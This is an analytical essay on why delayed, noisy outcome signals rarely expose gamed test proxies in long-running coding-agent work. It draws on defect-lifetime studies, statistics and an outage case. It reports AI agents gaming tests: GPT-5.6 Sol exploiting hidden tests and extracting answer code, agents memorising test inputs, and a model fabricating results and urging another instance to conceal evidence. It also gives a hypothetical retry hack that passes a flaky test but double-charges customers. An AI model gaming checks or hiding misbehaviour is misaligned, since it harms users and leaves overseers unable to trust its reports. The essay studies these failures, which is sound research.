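# Delay and noise in real-world outcome signals for autonomous agent work

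## Outcome signals and gamed proxies

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like read files and run programs, choosing each next step based on the results with little human direction. People can judge its work by two kinds of measurement. An *outcome signal* records the work's effects in the world, such as failures, repair effort, customer retention and revenue. A *proxy* is a measure that arrives soon after the work ends and stands in for the outcome, such as tests passed or a change accepted. Because proxies take minutes to measure while outcomes can take months, people mostly use proxies to guide the work. This reliance makes it possible to have a *gamed proxy*, one that an agent or a person has raised in ways that do not improve the outcome, or that harm it.

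### A week of agent work

Coding agents now run for days at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at the AI code editor company Cursor in which hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks. Worker agents each completed a task and pushed the change, and a judge agent decided at the end of every cycle whether to continue. Anthropic similarly divides work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and uses written notes to carry the project's state from one session to the next.

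The agent spends most of the week repeating a short loop. It takes an item from the task list, writes code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises until the tests pass, so nearly every cycle ends with a proxy for the real outcome.

An agent can run for a long time without producing good work, so run length is only a proxy for quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that take a human four to eight hours on their own in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Cursor warns in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) that when an agent works alone on a large task, a slightly wrong assumption can grow into a completely wrong solution. The main evidence in Cursor's post is the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that developers accept into the main code, which is also a proxy. Passing automatic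 checks is another. Lin reports that a three-week migration of Cursor's own code was passing them but "still needs careful review".

Outcome signals for work of this kind exist, but they are recent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a project in which parallel agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, into Rust in about two days. Two adversarial reviews checked each commit, and the agents then took about twelve more hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who works at Bun's owner, Anthropic, reported on 8 July that the company's coding tool had run on the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found convincing evidence of the new code in his own installed copy of the tool. Three quiet weeks provide good evidence about faults that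 appear quickly, but hardly any about faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

### The payment service

Suppose a coding agent spends a week on a payment service. One process sends a charge to the card processor, and another listens for the processor's confirmation and marks the order as paid. A test makes a pretend purchase, waits a moment and checks that the order reads "paid". The confirmation usually arrives before the check, but in one run out of fifty, say, it arrives after the check and the test fails. Programmers call this a race condition, and a test that fails now and then a flaky test.

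The agent adds a retry that sends the charge again and rechecks the order if it is not yet marked "paid". The test now fails only when both tries lose the race, which happens once in 2,500 runs if the tries are independent. The mock card processor accepts any number of charges, and the test checks only the order's status, so it doesn't detect the second charge. The tests pass, and a reviewer accepts the change in March.

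The agent could have fixed the problem properly by attaching a unique key to each purchase, so that the processor ignores repeat charges, and by making the test wait for the confirmation. This would have taken more work and produced the same passing test result.

Nothing goes wrong for eight months, because in ordinary traffic the confirmations arrive in time and the retry almost never fires. During a large sale in November, confirmations queue up, thousands of orders time out, and the service charges those customers twice. The company pays refunds, engineers spend days looking for the cause, and some customers leave.

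Between March and November the retry was a *latent defect*, a fault in running software that nobody has found and that has not yet caused a visible failure. The eight months are the *lag*, the time between a piece of work and its first observable effect. If the company counts incidents for 30 days after each change, those 30 days are its *observation window*, and it would count this change as a success. Statisticians call it *censoring* when observation ends before the event happens, because the record then gives only a minimum waiting time (here, "more than 30 days").

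The agent may also have left *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts in code or design that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. If it pasted the retry into three files, every later change to payments has to account for three copies. Such debt may never cause an incident with a specific date.

The retry counts as gaming regardless of the agent's motive, because the definition depends only on what happened to the proxy and the outcome.

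### How a score becomes behaviour

Part of the reason why an agent would reach for the retry lies in its training. In *reinforcement learning*, developers set a model a task, let it try many times, score each attempt and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable. In the simplest version each attempt moves the parameters in proportion to

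(R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score over all attempts, and π(attempt) is the probability the model gave that attempt. ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the flaky payment test, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Five pass, so b is 0.625. Each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.375 and each failing one −0.625. Two of the passing attempts repaired the race and three added a retry. The score doesn't distinguish between these solutions, so all five attempts get the same weight, and the retries receive three fifths of the total positive weight.

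The November refunds would separate them if they could be included in R, but developers don't hold up a training run for eight months to get them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Some developers do train on signals from real use, as Cursor does with its Composer model, but the user reactions it learns from also arrive quickly.

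### Agents that cheat on tests

One example of this behavior comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of coding tasks. The suite had over 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Such tests measure a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

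METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. Under its standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

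Even the lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since METR counted any cheating attempt it missed as a success. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate may not apply in other settings. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions. Any bias from this review would more likely have understated the cheating. OpenAI itself acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation of the model, quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

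METR has since moved on to longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The June result still matters here because it quantifies how much a gamed proxy can distort a judgement.

METR could compare behaviour with the rules of a test. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, came a step closer to outcomes. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of them an operating-system kernel, and two sets of tests for each. The agents could see and rerun the first set, which tried features one at a time. They never saw the second, which combined the same features the way a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates was the measure of gaming:

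Δ = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests)

Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests. On tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks with one above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test but failed all the hidden ones. One agent asked to build a compiler delivered a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

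Δ measures how far the visible score overstates the software's quality, whatever the cause, and a buyer of the software would care about that. Zhao and colleagues read any positive gap as gaming because the hidden tests cover only what is in the written specification. That inference seems hasty, because an agent that attempted the whole system and failed to make its parts work together leaves the same gap as one that memorised the answers.

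There is some evidence, however, that careful test design can block exploits, at least those the designers know how to recognise. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long coding tasks, recorded at least one attempted exploit on 15 of its 20 audited tasks. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as legitimate runs on the same task, but none earned any reward.

### The hope that reality punishes gaming

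Gamed proxies may not matter much in the long run if real-world outcomes, unlike test suites, have no loopholes. A customer who pays twice will complain even if the software passed every test. A company could then let its agents work, wait for the results, and drop or retrain the agents whose work turns out badly.

That works only if the harm surfaces. The double charge occurred only under heavy load, and if the company had replaced the service in October, nobody would have learned of the defect. Some defects stay hidden for years. Agents can also hide evidence themselves. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, since such a model may have learned to evade detection. Similarly, if a company punishes only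 the gaming that outcomes reveal, its agents may learn to game in ways that outcomes don't reveal.

Someone must also trace the harm to its source. This is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier decision deserves the credit or blame for a later result. By November the payment service has had hundreds of other changes, and the sale is the most obvious explanation. Even with a perfect record of who wrote which line, people could still disagree about the blame, because the race condition existed before the agent's work and the retry turned it into double charges. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly observes that in ordinary workplaces tasks connect to other tasks, and people may disagree about whether someone did a job well even after it is finished.

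The harm also has to stand out from chance. Suppose the company gets an average of 40 complaints a month about double charges, caused by confused customers and faults at banks. Chance alone will produce 50 or more in about 7% of months. A retry that adds ten complaints a month does real harm, but a single month of data will probably not reveal it. A test's *statistical power* is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and here it is low.

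Outcomes expose a gamed proxy only when the harm surfaces in time, engineers trace it to its cause, and it is large enough to distinguish from luck. Because all three conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. In a hypothetical case where each condition holds for half of the cases that meet the previous ones, outcomes expose one gamed proxy in eight.

### Lag, noise and confounding

The obstacles that could be lumped together as "noisy feedback" need different remedies. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, works for only one of these obstacles.

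Waiting longer can deal with lag, but the result may come too late to be useful. Lee notes that when Claude Opus 4.6 topped METR's chart, the model it displaced had been out for just two months. An outcome that takes eight months to measure may therefore concern a system that nobody uses any more. To avoid the wait, people can use a *surrogate*, which is an early measure, or a combination of them, used to predict a late outcome. For the payment service, this might be the number of repeated charge requests in the logs. A surrogate is still a proxy, so agents can game it.

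Random noise is the month-to-month variation that would occur even if nothing had changed. It shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the data halves it.

Confounding is the hardest of these problems to remove. A *confounder* distorts a comparison by affecting both which work someone did and how it turned out. Suppose the company compares its agent's changes with its engineers' changes, and managers send the agent mostly routine work. The numbers below are again invented.

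| Author | Routine changes that fail | Difficult changes that fail | All changes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Engineers | 2 of 200 (1%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |

The agent fails twice as often on each kind of work but still looks better overall. With 1,000 changes on each side, the standard error of the overall difference (its typical random scatter) is about 0.8 percentage points, so the agent's apparent lead of 1.4 points could be luck. With 100,000 on each side, the standard error falls to 0.08 points, which rules out luck and leaves the company certain of the wrong conclusion, that the agent is better.

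A more refined statistic, such as a *hazard ratio*, would not fix the comparison. Analysts often use this ratio when some changes have been in service for a year and others for a week. It measures how likely failure is at any moment in one group relative to another, among changes that have not failed yet. A ratio above 1 means that the first group tends to fail sooner. The method handles censoring well, but if these failures were spread evenly over time, the agent's ratio would be about 2 within each kind of work and well under 1 in the pooled data. To get the right answer, the company has to compare the agent with its engineers on the same kind of change, or assign changes to them at random.

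## How long defects stay hidden in software

The double charge in the payment example took eight months to appear, and many real defects take longer. Most measurements of this delay come from open-source projects, because anyone can read their full code history. Published medians range from five days to almost three years. Some of this spread comes from differences between projects, but much of it arises because researchers measure the delay between different events.

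### Where the clock starts and stops

After a fault enters the code, it can cause a first failure, be discovered and be repaired. The payment fault entered in March and caused its first failure during the November sale. Engineers discovered it some days later, when they traced the refunds to the retry, and then repaired it. An outcome signal depends on the interval from introduction to first failure, because a company has nothing to count until the fault causes a failure.

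These events don't always come in the same order. A reviewer might notice the retry in June, before it charges anyone twice. Other faults go undiscovered for years while causing failures, as when operators restart a server every week and never ask why it runs out of memory.

Developers log repairs carefully but rarely log first failures, so most published defect lifetimes are measured from introduction to repair. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured that interval for vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit. Vulnerabilities are an imperfect guide to ordinary defects because security researchers search for them, whereas hardly anyone looks for a refund rule that is wrong in rare cases. A customer who encounters that refund rule will probably complain, though, while an attacker who finds a vulnerability has a strong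 incentive to keep it secret.

### From the fix back to the fault

Researchers usually work out when a fault was introduced by tracing backwards from its fix. Git, the system in which most projects store their history, has a "blame" command that shows which commit (a recorded change to the code) last altered each line. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, applied it to more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They found the date of the previous change to every line that a fix deleted or changed, and took the most recent of those dates as the date the fault appeared.

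This method gives a minimum age. If someone tidied a faulty line a week before the fix, the fault looks a week old. About 6.5% of the vulnerabilities appeared to be less than ten days old, but Li and Paxson inspected these cases and found that the faults were older. The method gives no date when a fix only adds lines, as 22.8% of the fixes did.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked Li and Paxson's method against 1,171 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Developers and researchers had already identified by hand the commits that introduced these vulnerabilities. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method underestimated it by 347 days. Another method, VCCFinder, picks the commit that the blame command points to most often. Its makers had reported 96% accuracy, but it was right in only about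 40% of the hand-checked cases.

Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore gave up on finding the exact commit and estimated a date instead, as a weighted average:

estimated introduction = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i, and bᵢ is the number of times the blame command points to it. If the blame command points three times to a commit from 2015 and once to one from 2019, the estimate is 2016, while Li and Paxson's method would give 2019. On the hand-checked cases, the weighted average was 117 days too high. Single estimates are very poor, since the errors have a standard deviation of 933 days. Even an average over 20 vulnerabilities has a margin of error of about ±395 days, so anyone judging a single piece of work would learn little from a lifetime reconstructed this way.

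Often, a vulnerability also has no single commit that introduced it. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that a vulnerability takes at least four contributing commits on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a vulnerability's lifetime from the first contributing commit to the last fix. The contributing commits for one flaw in Linux's Bluetooth drivers spanned eight years, so the choice of starting commit can change the measured lifetime by that much.

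Linux kernel developers keep better records than most because, by convention, they tag a fix with the commit that introduced the bug. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits in January 2026. Someone who understood the bug identified each of these commits, rather than a formula. However, only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix have a tag, and Qu suspects that the well-documented bugs tend to be the more serious ones.

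### The faults missing from the record

Censoring is easy to handle when a company has a list of everything it is waiting on. Imagine that it follows 100 changes. Ten fail in their first month. Another 40 are only a month old, so nobody knows yet how they will do in their second. Of the remaining 50, five fail in the second month. A plain count gives 15 failures in 100, but this treats the 40 young changes as if they had already survived two months. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates month by month and uses only the changes still under observation:

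(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.81

So about 19% of changes fail within two months.

Nobody has a list of all latent defects, so a study that starts from fixes contains only the faults that someone has found. Statisticians call this omission truncation, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate cannot correct for it. The effect can be large. If a release's faults take four years to find on average, and each hidden fault has the same chance of being found from one year to the next, a researcher who collects the fixes after four years will have 63% of the faults, with an average lifetime of 1.7 years instead of four.

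In Qu's data, none of the recorded bugs that entered the kernel in 2010 were fixed within a year, and their average lifetime was 9.9 years. For bugs that entered in 2022, 69% were fixed within a year, and the average lifetime was 0.8 years. Qu warns that recent bugs haven't existed long enough to have long lifetimes, but still interprets the increase in bugs fixed within a year as real progress.

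These figures seem to overstate the improvement. According to Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), logging of kernel fixes began in 2013. If so, a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would hardly ever appear in the data, and the 0% reflects missing records. The 69% is also too high, because it is a share of only those 2022 bugs found by January 2026 and will fall as more are found. Some of the improvement may be real, since the share was 31% for bugs from 2014, but these data can't show how much.

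The average bug lifetime also depends on which fixes are counted. Qu found an average of 2.8 years for bugs fixed in 2025, compared with 2.1 years over the full history. The 2025 average was higher because developers were also fixing a backlog of very old bugs that year.

### The measured lifetimes

Li and Paxson estimated the minimum lifetime of each vulnerability. The figure other researchers cite most from their study is 438 days, which is the median of the projects' median lifetimes, so a project with one vulnerability counts as much as the Linux kernel with over 900. When they counted every vulnerability once, a third had lasted more than three years.

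Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 large C and C++ projects and found that vulnerabilities stayed in the code for a median of 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

Times are much shorter for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source programs by *fuzzing*, or feeding them machine-generated inputs until something breaks. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) reports a median of five days from introduction to detection and another 5.3 days to repair. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023), which also studied OSS-Fuzz, reports a median of 324 days from introduction to repair, although developers wrote the fix only two days after detection.

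The two results differ partly because the studies dated the start of a fault differently. Ding and Le Goues used the fuzzing service's own estimate of when a crash first became possible, which it gets by testing earlier versions of the program. This works best for new faults in a program that the service already tests. Keller and colleagues traced each fix back with the blame command, and 47% of the faults they could trace were older than the project's use of fuzzing. So five days is roughly how long a new crash goes undetected in a program that is already being fuzzed, while the 324 days include the time that old faults existed before fuzzing began.

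| Study | Faults | Interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | Vulnerabilities in 682 projects | Introduction to repair (minimum) | 438 days | not given |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Introduction to repair | 1,078 days | 1,501 days |
| Qu | Linux kernel bugs | Introduction to repair | about 260 days | about 770 days |
| Ding and Le Goues | Bugs found by fuzzing | Introduction to detection | 5 days | not given |
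| Keller and colleagues | Bugs found by fuzzing | Introduction to repair | 324 days | not given |

Keller and colleagues compare their bug lifetime figure of 324 days with Li and Paxson's 438 days and conclude that fuzzing has helped shorten lifetimes. The comparison is weak, because most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds are not security bugs and the two teams dated bugs differently.

Intermittent faults, like the race condition in the payment service, seem to last longer. Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of 34 days to detect bugs that it couldn't reliably reproduce, compared with four days for the rest. Developers left 86% of these flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. OSS-Fuzz usually reports a flaky bug only if it appears very often, so these figures leave out the rarest ones.

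There is less agreement on race conditions. In Qu's data they last 5.1 years on average, more than twice the figure for all kernel bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that some types of vulnerability outlive others when they pooled all projects, but the differences lost statistical significance within Linux, Chromium and Firefox. Some types are more common in projects where all vulnerabilities last longer, which is the same kind of confounding as in the comparison of agents with engineers. Qu studied a single project, so this confounding can't explain the 5.1 years. But Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in the commit messages, and every type in the table has a longer average lifetime than kernel bugs as a whole, so sorting by keyword may favour long-lived bugs. Race conditions probably do stay hidden longer than most faults, but nobody has measured the difference well.

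*Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) covers Defects4J and BugsInPy, two collections of reproducible bugs from 16 Java and Python projects. Many faults lasted less than a day. Most of the others lasted for months and some for years, and their most common range was 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python projects.

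Callaghan and colleagues dated each fault to the oldest version in which its tests exposed it, using earlier work that had run those tests on the other versions in the collection. They acknowledge that this method underestimates lifetimes. It may also have produced some of the same-day fixes, since a fault that shows up in no other version gets a lifetime close to zero. The long tail is the safer finding, because the method can only understate its length.

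### Why the tail is so long

If every defect had the same constant chance of surfacing each day, lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution, whose median is 69% of its mean. The median lifetime of Qu's kernel bugs is about a third of the mean, so there are more very short and very long lifetimes than a single rate would produce. Callaghan and colleagues likewise found that the best-fitting exponential curve underestimates the number of long-lived faults.

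Some defects may stay hidden longer than others because they are harder to trigger. A wrong label on a button is visible the first time someone opens the page. Qu describes a bug at the other extreme in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock there, but the fix sometimes made the kernel count two uses of a connection record and release only one, so the record's memory was never freed. A developer had to run a stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce the bug, and nobody fixed it until August 2025.

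A small model shows what a mixture of rates does. Half of the defects surface after 10 days on average and the other half after 1,000 days, each half at its own constant rate. Then

share surfaced by day t = 1 − ½e^(−t/10) − ½e^(−t/1000)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if all defects shared one rate with the same overall average, 505 days.

| Day | Fast half | Slow half | All defects | Single rate |
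|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 3% | 49% | 6% |
| 90 | 100% | 9% | 54% | 16% |
| 365 | 100% | 31% | 65% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 86% |

Nearly half of the defects surface in the first 30 days, but only about 4% surface in the next 30, so a company gains very little by extending its observation window from 30 to 90 days. Half of the defects are still hidden, though the company could easily mistake the sudden drop for a sign that it has found almost all of them. Of the defects that remain on day 30, 95% belong to the half that surfaces slowly. A slow defect takes another 1,000 days to surface on average, however long it has already been hidden.

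The vulnerability lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured appear to contradict the model. A single exponential curve fits them well up to about 5,000 days, and their median is 72% of the mean, close to what a single rate predicts. This is probably because the researchers counted only vulnerabilities with an entry in the public CVE list. They point out that many of the kernel bugs that fuzzers find never get an entry, some because developers fix them before the next release. If the count misses short-lived faults, it covers mostly the slow part of the mixture, which on its own looks like a single rate.

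Ding and Le Goues also describe the OSS-Fuzz detection times as exponentially distributed, but they cite a very small p-value from a goodness-of-fit test, which would normally be evidence against that distribution.

The model gives each defect a fixed trigger rate, but in practice a defect can be almost impossible to trigger for months and then become easy to trigger when traffic or hardware changes.

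### What survives testing

Tests mostly remove the defects that trigger easily. Suppose a program has 100 defects, half fast to trigger and half slow. Its test suite exercises it about as thoroughly as 30 days of ordinary use would, and developers fix everything the tests find before release. The tests remove 47 or 48 of the fast defects but only one or two of the slow ones. About 51 defects remain, nearly all of them slow.

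The tests reduce the number of defects that surface in the first 30 days after release from 49 to about four, a factor of 13, but they only halve the total number of defects. After a full year, two thirds of the remaining defects are still hidden. The tests improved the software, but they also made the early outcome signal look much better than the software is. As tests get better at catching easy faults, a month with few failures becomes weaker evidence about the remaining defects.

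A coding agent that revises its work until the tests pass delivers only the defects that the tests missed. Gaming the tests makes the problem worse by hiding defects they would have caught. The retry in the payment service, for example, left the race condition in place but made it trigger rarely. An honest fix and a gamed one will therefore both look good during their first weeks in service.

The exact figures assume that tests trigger faults in the same proportions as real use. Real tests can miss even easily triggered faults if they run under different conditions.

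### The Microsoft 365 outage

A well-documented example is the 12 November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email and office services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes at length from an explanation by Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the platform.

In July, Microsoft deployed a fix for its networking gateways, the servers that pass users' requests to services such as email. The fix contained a defect that made servers stop responding under some workloads by causing lock contention, in which many tasks queue for a resource that only one can use at a time. As a precaution, Microsoft rolled out the update worldwide over several weeks, and it saw no problem for more than three months.

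Its load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic from the real service and ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

In November two unrelated events changed the conditions. On the 11th, a separate problem took nearly 14% of the gateways' server capacity offline. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, from an alternative gateway to the one that also serves Exchange Online, the email service. According to Lamanna, the missing capacity would have done no harm on its own.

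The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, during the busiest part of the American day. Requests piled up and servers stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to other servers, which then had more load and hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. A safeguard meant to contain the failure within one part of the network also failed, as Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) recounts.

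The defect's age slowed the recovery. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft's normal tools for undoing an update could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that returned the connection-handling code to an older, stable state. They also had to restart servers in groups, because backlogged traffic kept overwhelming the machines that came back online. The main impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, almost 24 hours after it began. Microsoft found no sign of malicious activity and did not name AI as a cause.

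Even with a 90-day observation window, the July fix would have counted as a success. Almost all of the lag came before the first failure. Once the gateways failed, engineers needed about a day to find the defect and repair the service. Waiting longer didn't make the defect easier to see, because it had no visible effect until the load changed, and the tests had never included that load on that hardware.

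### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI tools now find software flaws much faster and more cheaply than people could. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which the security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier.

These counts don't show whether defects now have shorter lifetimes. More discoveries could mean that tools are catching new faults sooner, that they are finding old faults, or that developers are writing more faulty code. If the tools are mainly clearing a backlog of old faults, the average lifetime of the faults that developers fix should rise at first and fall only later.

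Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this pattern after modern fuzzing tools spread around 2016 and didn't find it. Memory faults are the natural target of fuzzers, but their lifetimes in Linux followed the same upward trend as those of other vulnerabilities. Across all projects, the average lifetime of a fixed vulnerability grew by about 43 days a year. Fuzzers had found thousands of kernel bugs by then, but most never got a CVE entry, so the data would not show whether those bugs were found faster. The same could happen with AI tools.

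The largest gain would come from catching a fault on the day someone writes it. Qu built a model that tries to do this for the Linux kernel. Among 2024 commits that it had not seen in training, it flagged 92.2% of those that introduced known bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. But people had already found those bugs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model catches bugs that are still hidden, which are mostly the kind that take a long time to find. Qu also expects it to miss logic errors that leave no recognisable pattern in the code, and a retry that charges customers twice could well be one of these.

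Faster discovery may also lead to outages. In Kitson's article, Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security argues that cheap detection forces companies to rush out emergency patches without extensive testing, and that these patches have caused some of the recent outages in banking, transport and office software. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the incidents were unrelated, although he accepted that security updates can make systems temporarily unstable. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that there was currently no evidence of a link between the outages. Itzchakov could be right even if the outages are unrelated, since each could come from a different hurried patch.

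Older evidence makes it plausible that security fixes introduce new defects. Li and Paxson found that nearly 5% of security fixes harmed the software in some other way and that 7% failed to close the hole completely. At that 5% rate, 1,200 separate fixes would cause about 60 new problems. A fix also introduced the defect behind Microsoft's own outage, but Microsoft took several weeks to roll that fix out, so a hurried release is not the obvious explanation. If November's patches contain defects that stay hidden for as long as that one did, some of the harm will not appear until 2027.

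## How long technical debt takes to show

Unlike a latent defect, which is revealed by a first failure even if that takes years, technical debt has no single event that reveals it. It has an effect only when someone next changes the code. The work is then slower and needs more repairs, both of which are easy to mistake for the ordinary difficulty of programming.

### A cost without a date

Suppose the agent in the payment example did paste its retry into three files instead of writing it once. This saved two hours in March but adds half an hour to every later change to the retry. The time until the extra work cancels the saving, in years, is

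hours saved ÷ (extra hours per change × changes per year)

Four changes to the retry take four months if the team makes one a month, or four years if it makes one a year. If the company replaces the service within those four years, the shortcut was a good decision. The lag therefore depends on how often people work on the code as well as on how bad the code is.

The harm from technical debt is hard to see even when it occurs. If a change takes five hours instead of four and a half, the developer can't know about the lost half hour, because nobody made the same change to a cleaner version of the code. A developer who updates two copies of duplicated code but misses the third creates a new defect, which the project's history will show as that developer's mistake.

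Researchers have mostly measured proxies for the cost of technical debt. Some count warnings from code analysis tools, some track the pace of whole projects, and some record how soon people change the code again.

### Warnings that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits that five AI coding assistants had written or helped to write in 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis, which inspects code without running it, on the changed files before and after each commit. They attributed a warning to the AI if it was new and concerned a line that the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues.

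Code smells, which make code harder to understand or change, accounted for 89% of the issues. Typical examples are unused variables and error handlers that catch every error and ignore it. Another 6% were correctness errors, and 5% were security weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there.

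| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of these issues still present does not fall with age, as it would if developers cleared them at a steady pace. One explanation is that developers remove most issues soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. This is consistent with almost 79% of the issues from the latest three months having already gone. It would resemble the mixture of fast and slow defects in the previous section.

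The table can't confirm this, because each row contains different issues from different months and projects, rather than one set of issues followed as it aged. Issues also count as "gone" if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, not only if someone repaired them. Liu and colleagues also collected commits from every branch of each project, including branches that may never have been merged into the main version. An untouched issue on an abandoned branch would look resolved, which could make the youngest group look cleaner than it is. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, the survival label was right for about 85% of them.

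Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a trace in the project's history, so a supposedly human sample would contain AI code. The 22.7% could therefore be better or worse than the figure for human code. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human-written code also last a long time.

AI-authored commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The number of surviving AI-introduced issues passed 100,000 by February 2026. It would have risen with the volume of AI code even if developers had kept cleaning up at the same rate.

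A warning is only a proxy for the work a problem will cause later. An unused variable in the PDF editor Stirling-PDF was gone the next day and probably took up a few minutes of a developer's time. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, a reference to a variable that didn't exist made one function crash, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. An error handler that ignores every error may cause no extra work until a developer spends a day looking for the failure it hides.

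### The pace of a whole project

Project speed is a more direct measure of the harm from technical debt. In *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues studied 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), development sped up for a time, but code complexity and analysis warnings rose and stayed high, which slowed the projects in the long term. Anyone who stopped measuring during the fast period would have judged Cursor a clear success.

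He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in projects that did not. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share, but not the effect of a cause that arrives together with the tool. For example, a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to write a large new feature, which would bring a burst of activity and more complex code whichever tool the team used.

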